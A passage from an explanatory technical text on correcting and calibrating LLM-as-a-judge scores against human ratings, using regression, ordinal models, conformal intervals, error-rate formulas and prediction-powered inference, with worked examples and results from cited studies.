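Human ratings can correct the level and spread of a model's scores and the width of its intervals, but they help little when the model ranks papers poorly. After correction, such a model gives most papers a score near the human average and an interval that covers much of the scale.

Some human ratings are usually needed. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's scores alone can reveal the true ranking of several AI systems on a two-point scale, provided that the judge makes the same kinds of error with every system and gives the higher score to good answers more often than to bad ones. The paper also proves that on scales with three or more points, even an unlimited number of the judge's scores may not determine the ranking.

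Suppose a judge gives every answer from system A a 2 out of 3. It gives 30% of system B's answers a 1, 30% a 2 and 40% a 3, for an average of 2.1. If the judge is always right, B is better. But if the judge gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1, then 60% of B's answers deserve a 1 and 40% deserve a 3. B's true average is then 1.8, and A is better. Both explanations fit the judge's scores, so someone has to rate some of the answers to find out which is right.

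### Correcting single scores

The simplest correction fits a straight line to papers that both people and the model have rated:

corrected score = human mean + b × (model's score − model's mean)

The slope b equals r × σ_H / σ_A, as in the earlier section on spread. Suppose the model's scores average 6.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the human scores average 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the two correlate at 0.4. The slope is then 0.4 × 1.3 / 0.9 = 0.58, so a paper the model scored 8 gets a corrected score of 5.2 + 0.58 × (8 − 6.8) = 5.9. Using this slope avoids the extra error from stretching the scores to match the human spread.

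In this example, 100 rated papers would give the mean bias to within about 0.3 points and the slope to within about 0.26, which is a much larger error relative to the slope's size. Having each person rate different papers is a better use of their time than having several people rate the same few, because noise in the human ratings averages out across papers.

A straight line is less suitable for scales with only a few possible scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a model called Bridge that predicts the probability of each human score instead. It assumes that people see an answer as having quality Z, and that the probability of a person giving a score of k or higher is

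1 / (1 + e^−(Z − α))

where α is the threshold for score k. The judge has its own thresholds, and it responds to a different quantity:

Z_judge = β × Z + γ × X

X is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and the model can include several. β measures how strongly the judge responds to the quality people see. γ measures how much the feature shifts the judge's scores when people's opinion stays the same.

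To fit the model, a program takes the judge's probabilities for each score, from tokens or repeated answers, and converts them into Z_judge. It then runs an ordinal regression to predict the human ratings from Z_judge and X.

Suppose the scale has only two scores, "unsatisfactory" and "satisfactory", and the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being satisfactory. The log odds are ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. If β is 2, γ is −0.5 and both thresholds are 0, an answer of average length has Z = 2.20 / 2 = 1.10, which gives a 75% chance that a person finds it satisfactory. For an answer one standard deviation longer, Z = (2.20 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.35, so the chance rises to 79%.

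Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 2,780 answers that people had rated on a five-point scale and 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge predicted human ratings more accurately than the judges' raw probabilities did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. Ordinary logistic regression also improved on the raw probabilities, but Bridge did at least as well on the pairs and clearly better on the rated answers. Putting human-rated examples in the prompt worked poorly.

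Adding features sometimes improved the predictions a little more, but the features are mainly useful for showing where judges and people differ. The table gives γ for three judges. A negative γ means the judge rewards the feature less than people do.

| Feature | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer text (rated answers) | −0.83 | −0.39 | −0.78 |
| Longer text (Chatbot Arena) | −2.05 | −0.54 | −1.61 |
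| More creative or engaging (Chatbot Arena) | −1.27 | −0.32 | −1.10 |
| More bold text (Chatbot Arena) | +0.74 | +0.25 | +0.77 |

When people consider two answers equally good, GPT-4.1-nano's odds of giving a high score are less than half as large for an answer that is one standard deviation longer (e^−0.83 = 0.44). Judges can still favour long answers, as studies commonly find, if people favour them even more. Rangel and Davalos found the same pattern in school essays, where length correlated more strongly with human scores than with models' scores.

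These are associations, so they don't show that lengthening an answer would widen the gap. The differences were not significant for technical questions, although splitting the data left fewer questions to test.

### How conformal prediction works

A correction to single scores says nothing about how far off each corrected score may be. Split conformal prediction turns past errors into intervals for new items:

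1. Collect n papers that both people and the model have rated and that played no part in fitting the correction.
2. Calculate the distance between the model's score and the human reference for each paper.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For an interval with a stated probability of 1 − α, take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Give each new paper an interval from q below the model's score to q above it.

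Suppose the errors on nine papers are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0. For an 80% interval, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth error, 1.8. If the model scores a new paper at 6.5, its interval runs from 4.7 to 8.3.

The method works because, when the new paper's error is ranked with the other nine, it is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions. In eight of those positions, it is no larger than 1.8. This reasoning requires only that the new paper resembles the rated ones. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be accurate. If no errors are tied, the coverage exceeds the stated level by at most 1/(n + 1).

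The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of papers that people might have rated. With 100 rated papers, the true coverage of a 90% interval is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%, and with fewer papers it varies more. The position in step 3 can't be larger than n, so a 90% interval needs at least nine rated papers, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99.

Intervals from an inaccurate model have the same coverage as those from an accurate one, but they are wider. If errors follow a bell curve and a regression has corrected the scores, the interval is √(1 − r²) times as wide as one computed without the model, where r is the correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, using the model narrows the interval by only 13%.

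A model with a correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval for the average of three NeurIPS reviewers from ±2.2 points to ±1.9. Even a perfect model would only narrow it to ±1.2, because nobody can predict the reviewers' individual opinions.

### Conformal intervals for judges' ratings

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* compares nine conformal methods on three judges: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1. All nine start from the probabilities the judge gave to each score from 1 to 5. The researchers used half of each dataset to set the intervals and half to test them, and repeated this with 30 random splits.

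The table shows results for the DeepSeek-based judge with 90% intervals. Quantile regression predicts the two ends of the interval from the judge's probabilities and then applies a conformal adjustment. R2CCP predicts how likely each part of the scale is. The researchers considered it the best compromise between interval width and coverage.

| Material | R2CCP width | R2CCP coverage | Quantile regression width | Quantile regression coverage |
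|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | 0.69 | 90.4% | 1.16 | 93.9% |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.89 | 90.1% | 1.31 | 93.0% |
| Summaries, relevance | 2.00 | 89.8% | 2.13 | 91.1% |
| Summaries, coherence | 2.30 | 90.1% | 2.67 | 92.5% |
| Reasoning, GSM8K | 1.88 | 85.3% | 3.46 | 95.6% |
| Reasoning, DROP | 2.29 | 86.4% | 3.83 | 96.4% |
| Reasoning, CosmosQA | 2.94 | 87.0% | 3.48 | 96.7% |

A scale from 1 to 5 is only 4 points long, so an interval 3.83 points wide rules out almost nothing. The intervals for consistency are narrow, but that may have little to do with the judge. Experts gave most of these summaries a 5, so a fixed interval near the top of the scale could be narrow and still contain most of their ratings. To measure the judge's contribution, researchers would have to compare its intervals with ones built from human ratings alone.

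The researchers attribute the low coverage on the reasoning datasets to their small size, about 200 items each. But small samples should make a conformal method's coverage erratic, not consistently low.

Moving each end of an interval to a nearby permitted score removed much of the shortfall. On a whole-number scale, for example, an interval of 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the score 3, but rounding its ends to 2 and 4 adds those two scores. Rounding an end inward doesn't exclude any permitted score, while rounding it outward adds one. For one method and judge, coverage on a reasoning dataset rose from 86.0% to 95.5% while the average width stayed at 1.91 points, so many human scores must have been just outside the original intervals.

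Two methods treat the judge's probabilities as probabilities of human scores, and they sometimes failed badly. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, their intervals for fluency contained the human score only about 14% of the time. The judge's fluency scores were off by almost two points on average. These two methods probably carried that error into their intervals, while the others learned to correct it from human ratings.

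### Using the midpoint as a score

The midpoint of a conformal interval can replace the judge's original score. The next table compares GPT-4o mini's written scores with the midpoints of its R2CCP intervals. It also gives rank correlations for the probability-weighted mean, because that was a stronger baseline than the written score on most criteria.

| Criterion | Mean absolute error, written score | Mean absolute error, midpoint | Rank correlation, weighted mean | Rank correlation, midpoint |
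|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Consistency | 1.07 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | 1.98 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Relevance | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The midpoints were much closer to the human scores but ranked the summaries no better. A regression on human ratings should achieve this, and a straight line fitted to the same ratings might have done about as well. The DeepSeek-based judge was a partial exception, since its rank correlation for coherence rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Its five probabilities apparently contained information missing from their mean.

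Showing the interval to the judge and asking it to rate again was less useful. When a judge had given a 4 and the interval ran from 4.33 to 5, it often did not raise its rating to 5. If it could use fractions, it usually chose 4.33, the nearest end of the interval.

### Repairing intervals around factual estimates

Conformal prediction can also widen intervals that a model states in words. Epstein and colleagues measured the distance from each true value to the nearest end of the model's interval, counting it as negative when the value lay inside. They extended both ends of every new interval by the suitable quantile of these distances. The corrected intervals came close to the stated coverage. The table shows three models' average interval scores on rough estimates; lower scores are better.

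| Stated level | Original intervals | Corrected intervals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The extra width was therefore worthwhile at every level.

Adding the same amount to every interval works for answers given as powers of ten, but not for a mixture of percentages and salaries. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided each error by the width of the model's own interval. Suppose the suitable quantile of these ratios is 2. An estimate of 30% with an interval of 27% to 33% has a width of 6 points, so the corrected interval extends 12 points on each side of the estimate, from 18% to 42%.

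After correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort setting and dataset. But each correction relied on at most 30 answers. With 30 answers ranked from smallest to largest error, the method uses the error at position 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, for a 95% interval. The single largest error therefore determines the width of every interval. Some groups had fewer answers, and with fewer than 19 the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

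This correction also leaves the centre of each interval where it was. The models' estimates for the American health questions were usually too low, so widening the intervals equally on both sides usually wastes the width added at the bottom. Regressing the true values on the estimates first would move the centres.

### Combining several judges

Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, extends the method to several judges. The extended method computes a conformal interval for each judge, averages the intervals' endpoints using weights based on how well each judge agrees with the others, and applies a second conformal adjustment to the result. Liu tested it on the same datasets and the same three judges.

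The combined intervals were no better than a typical single judge's. With R2CCP, the three judges' intervals for coherence averaged 2.45 points wide and covered 89.8% of human scores on average. The combined intervals were 2.44 points wide, with the same coverage. With another method, the combined intervals covered only 74% of human scores on CosmosQA, which was also the three judges' average. The second adjustment should have raised coverage to about 90%, so the results don't show that it worked as intended.

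A more promising approach might be to use one regression to predict human ratings from all the judges' probabilities, then build a single interval around the prediction. The judges' errors could then cancel before anyone measures them.

### Correcting an average

Developers often need only an average, such as the share of a system's answers that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

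Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The share of answers that the judge accepts is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In Lee and colleagues' main example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 60% of a system's answers, the share that is actually correct is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 50%. This judge also understates differences between systems. It would accept 42% of the answers from a system that is right 20% of the time, and 84% from one that is right 90% of the time.

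People have to rate a sample of answers to estimate q₁ and q₀, and the uncertainty in these estimates can cancel the benefit of using a judge. Suppose they rate 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the true share of correct answers is 50%. Even if the judge checks an unlimited number of answers, the corrected share has a 95% margin of error of 8.9 percentage points. If people instead rated 200 randomly chosen answers and used no judge, the margin would be 6.9 points.

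Lee and colleagues show that when a judge's q₁ and q₀ are equal, the correction beats human ratings alone only if both are above about 85%, and that this threshold is higher when the true share is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The formula can be extended to rating scales by using the probability of each judge score given each human score. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-point review scale, using 200 papers with known ratings and a judge that avoided extreme scores. The table gives averages over ten simulations.

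| Rating | True number | Judge's number | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Reject | 150 | 127 | 150 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 322 | 280 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 312 | 265 |
| Accept | 200 | 157 | 195 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43 | 57 |

On average, the correction removed most of the compression, but its results were noisy. The reported standard errors imply that the corrected number of weak rejects typically varied by about 37 papers between simulations, compared with about 11 for the judge's uncorrected number. Only about ten of the 200 rated papers were strong rejects, so the estimates of the judge's error rates for that category were very imprecise. The method also doesn't identify which papers the judge misrated.

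### How many human ratings can a judge save?

Another correction, called prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over many items and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the few items that people rated. If a judge's scores average 6.8 over 5,000 papers, and people score a random 100 of them 1.5 points lower on average than the judge does, the corrected average is 5.3. A poor judge can add noise, so the judge's part gets less weight when its scores correlate weakly with human ones. With this weighting, the correction can't do worse than human ratings alone, apart from the error in estimating the weight.

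Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated how much this can save. With unlimited scores from the judge, n human ratings are worth as much as

n / (1 − r²)

human ratings without a judge, where r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 ratings are worth 133. At 0.7 they are worth 196, and at 0.9 they are worth 526. For yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better using the scores alone.

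In Lee and colleagues' example, r² is 0.375, so 200 human ratings give the same precision as 320 would alone. The margin of error falls from 6.9 to 5.5 points, whereas the error-rate formula raised it to 8.9.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, r² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the value of the human ratings.

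Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, it also rejects correct answers amounting to 10% of the total, so only half of its rejections are justified. The squared correlation between verdicts and correctness (r²) is 0.44, so 100 human ratings combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 human ratings alone.

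Most savings in practice were smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on exam questions and chatbot conversations, and found that the judges less than doubled the value of the human ratings, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but the value of the human ratings still less than doubled when the model being judged was better than the judge.

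The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is mathematical, so it applies equally to newer ones. A judge can exceed it when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many errors as the system it evaluates could make each human rating as informative as up to four ratings used alone.

In peer review, disagreement among reviewers limits how well a model can predict a single reviewer's score. With the NeurIPS 2014 figures, even a perfect model would have an r² of only 0.46. If a conference combined 100 reviews with a perfect model's scores to estimate its average review score, the estimate would be at most as precise as one from 185 reviews alone.

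Unlike prediction-powered inference, the error-rate formula still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before. Suppose people rated a sample in which half of the answers were correct, and the new system is right 80% of the time. The judge from Lee and colleagues' example accepts 78% of the new answers. In the rated sample it accepted 60%, which was 10 points too many, so prediction-powered inference gives 78 − 10 = 68%. The error-rate formula gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%.

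### Carrying a correction from one domain to another

A correction learned on one kind of material would save work if it also applied to others. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. The judges stated the probability that an answer was correct, and automatic checks, not people, determined whether it was.

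Afrin and Shihab focused on two standard corrections. Temperature scaling divides the log odds of the stated probability by a number T. A stated probability of 95% has log odds of 2.94, and a T of 3 reduces them to 0.98, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift every probability up or down.

The table covers the main test, which used eight small open models and 448 combinations of a judge, a task for fitting the correction and a task for applying it. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

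| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Cases in which it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | −0.05 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another task | −0.15 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all the other tasks | −0.16 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from 16 local answers | −0.14 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 local answers | −0.17 | 9% |

Sixteen labelled answers from the new task were more useful than a correction fitted on a different task. Platt scaling may transfer poorly because its added constant depends on how often answers are correct in the original task. Correcting the mean bias of a model's ratings could have the same problem. For example, a single rescaling for all ICLR papers left the scores of learning theory papers too low.

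Platt scaling fitted on another task seems to do more harm to better judges. It did harm in 55% of cases for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.05 on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the same task lowered the Brier score by 0.05 and never did harm. These judges' original probabilities were more accurate, so they needed less correction.

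It's hard to predict which corrections will transfer from one task to another. The harm from Platt scaling correlated at only 0.25 with the difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks, and at 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal test for rejecting bad corrections, but even with 1,024 labelled answers it detected only 13% of the bad ones.

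Each task had only 40 answers, so results for individual pairs of tasks are noisy. No similar audit seems to exist for human ratings of quality, where people disagree about the right score.

### Changes in the model or the prompt

A correction also applies only to the model and prompt used to estimate it. In the ICLR study, estimating DeepSeek-V3.2's bias with the baseline prompt and then applying that correction to scores from the marking-down prompt would make them about 1.4 points too low. A company can cause a similar error by replacing a model without changing its name.

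Continuing to collect a few human ratings would reveal such changes. If the 90% intervals still work, they should miss the human rating for about five of 50 newly rated papers, and they would miss ten or more only about 2% of the time.

### Coverage within groups

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all items, not for each kind of item. Suppose the 90% intervals contain the human score for 97% of ordinary papers but only 62% of unusual ones. If a fifth of papers are unusual, overall coverage is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. But an editor who uses the intervals mainly for unusual papers would find that they miss the human score about 38% of the time, not 10%.

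Intervals may also miss more than 10% of the time for papers selected for their high scores, because those papers include many that the model overrated.

Researchers can set the intervals separately for each field or each range of model scores, which guarantees coverage within those groups, but every group then needs its own human ratings. Researchers can't group papers by human score, because new papers don't have one yet.

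### Which raters the correction represents

Corrected scores and intervals predict the ratings of people like those who supplied the human reference ratings. A correction based on the experts' ratings in Narayanan's study, for example, would not help much in predicting the crowdworkers' ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that if teachers systematically underrate essays in certain linguistic styles, the correction will reproduce that bias. The intervals could still cover the teachers' scores perfectly.

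How often an interval contains the human score also depends on how many raters are averaged. The perfect model's interval of 1.2 points on either side is calibrated for the average of three NeurIPS reviewers, and would contain a single reviewer's score only about 66% of the time. The score from one harsh review could therefore fall outside the interval even when the interval is correctly calibrated for the average.
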